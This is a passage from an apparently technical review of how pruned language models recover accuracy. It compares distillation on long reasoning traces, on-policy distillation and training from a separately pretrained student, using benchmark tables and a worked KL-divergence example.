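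For example, if $V$ contained only the first axis of a two-dimensional space, a change of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The table shows the effect on MATH-500, averaged over the nine combinations of teacher pair and student. Markers are words such as "wait" and "recheck".

| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |
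| Trained on short solutions | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3 |
| Trained on long traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| Long traces, shared directions deleted | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |

Training on long traces made the students hesitate and recheck, and roughly halved their accuracy. They seem to have learned a reasoning model's style without much of its skill. Deleting a few directions removed the hesitation and rechecking and restored most of the accuracy. Shorter answers alone do not explain the improvement, because accuracy was only 16.0 when the unedited students were stopped at the same length.

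The evidence for a separate store of "thinking" is weaker. In two of the three pairs, the deletion removed most of what training had added and returned the students to roughly their original behaviour. Deleting random directions of the change often worked almost as well. The choice of training problems also put long traces at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues kept only problems that every version of the teacher could solve, including the one that answered briefly, so none of them needed a long solution. Each pair had at most 2,261 problems, so the students may have stopped during an early drop in accuracy that more data would have reversed. Larger models seem to go through such a drop when they begin to learn from long traces.

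Even so, the result is a reason not to judge recovery by a model's wording. A pruned model may start writing "wait, let me check" after training on traces, but that is no evidence that it can check anything.

### Feedback on the student's own attempts

Training on a teacher's text gives a student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and this matters more for a damaged model. During training, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, which may contain mistakes the teacher would never have made.

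On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. The student writes a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point in that solution. A common loss is the reverse KL divergence, with $q$ for the student and $p$ for the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

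Suppose the pruned model that calculated 32 × 6 as 364 when counting eggs gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.60 after "32 × 6 =", the digit 1 a probability of 0.30 and everything else 0.10, while the teacher gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Treating "everything else" as one option, the divergence at this position is 0.60 ln 60 + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.98) + 0.10 ln 10, or about 2.3, and training to reduce it pushes the model strongly towards the 1. Reinforcement learning would only mark the whole solution as wrong, without showing where the error occurred.

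Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8B student that had already trained on its teachers' answers and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in about 1,800. This is strong evidence that dense feedback is efficient when a good teacher exists. However, the student had not been pruned and could already solve more than half of the problems, whereas a badly pruned model might rarely produce answers good enough to be worth correcting.

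Researchers have begun to use the method on pruned models, with the unpruned model as the teacher. Jiang and colleagues describe a recovery in two stages. The student first trains on the teacher's responses, which restores only part of its accuracy, and then trains on its own attempts. *ShortOPD* (2026) proposes starting with short attempts and moving to long ones.

The egg example also shows how the feedback can fail. Once the student has written 364, the next step is 364 × 7, and a good teacher will also predict 2,548. The divergence is close to zero from there on, although the answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues point to a documented form of this problem, in which the student repeats itself and the teacher, given the repeated text, predicts more repetition. A student can therefore match its teacher closely on the student's own attempts and still reason badly. To find the damage, Jiang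 and colleagues compare the two models on text that the teacher wrote.

### A cut model or a separately trained one

A developer who needs a small model could also start from one that is already pretrained instead of cutting down a larger one. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, compared the two starting points using a teacher with 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia family. One student was a shallower copy of the teacher, and the other was Pythia's own 1.4B model, which had been trained from scratch. Both were then trained on 100 million tokens of educational web text, with either ordinary next-token prediction or distillation from the teacher's internal activations and output probabilities.

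| HellaSwag accuracy | No further training | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from the teacher | 26.2 | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| Pretrained separately | 41.6 | 41.5 | 41.3–41.7 |

The distilled shallow student did no measurably better than random guessing, which would score 25. Swift and Psounis dropped shallow students from the rest of their work and recommend starting from a pretrained model.

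The advice is sound at this budget, but the table is little evidence of what distillation does. The pretrained student led because it had already been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, and distilling it changed its score by less than half a point. In their later tests, their best method raised the student's average over nine benchmarks from 42.4 to 43.6, and with five times as much data the average was slightly lower, at 42.6. They compared the cut student with the pretrained one only on HellaSwag. Neither that comparison nor the later tests included a mathematics benchmark such as GSM8K.

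NVIDIA's Llama students had almost a thousand times as much training after the cut. Sreenivas and colleagues list them beside Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google pretrained separately, also with distillation:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Shallower Llama | Narrower Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the token tables | 2.0B | 3.5B | 3.7B |
| Training tokens for the small model | 2,000B | 94B | 94B |
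| HellaSwag | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K after tuning | 52.2 | 71.1 | 79.8 |

The shallower student caught up on HellaSwag and led by 7 points on MMLU, but before tuning it was 7 points behind in mathematics. It also had the advantage of being larger. Still, the table shows that a shallow student can overcome the poor start that Swift and Psounis saw, given enough training. In another experiment, with an 8B student of Mistral NeMo, Sreenivas and colleagues found that weights cut from the teacher were a much better starting point for distillation than random ones. The teacher's weights are therefore useful, but unlike a finished small model, a cut model needs a long period of training before the benefit appears.

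### Shape and training data together

None of these studies shows whether a shallower student needs different training from a narrower one. Sreenivas and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data at every stage. Shrestha and colleagues varied the data and the training method but only removed layers, while Jiang and colleagues only narrowed the MLPs. The students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, those in the Qwen3 comparison and those of Kim and colleagues were not pruned.

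The Llama pair suggests that mathematical training may do more for a student that has lost layers than for one that has lost width. NVIDIA's tuning multiplied the shallower student's odds of solving a GSM8K problem by about 12 and the narrower one's by less than 6. But the tests before and after tuning used different prompts, and the gap between the students in code grew slightly over the same period.

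A direct test would cut one teacher into a shallower student and a narrower one, then train three copies of each with the same amount of compute. One copy would learn from the teacher's probabilities on general text, another from reasoning traces, and the third from feedback on its own attempts. If the shallower student caught up with the narrower one after training on traces but not on general text, its weakness in mathematics would be largely due to its training. If it stayed behind in all three cases, the missing layers would be the better explanation. No published experiment appears to have done this.
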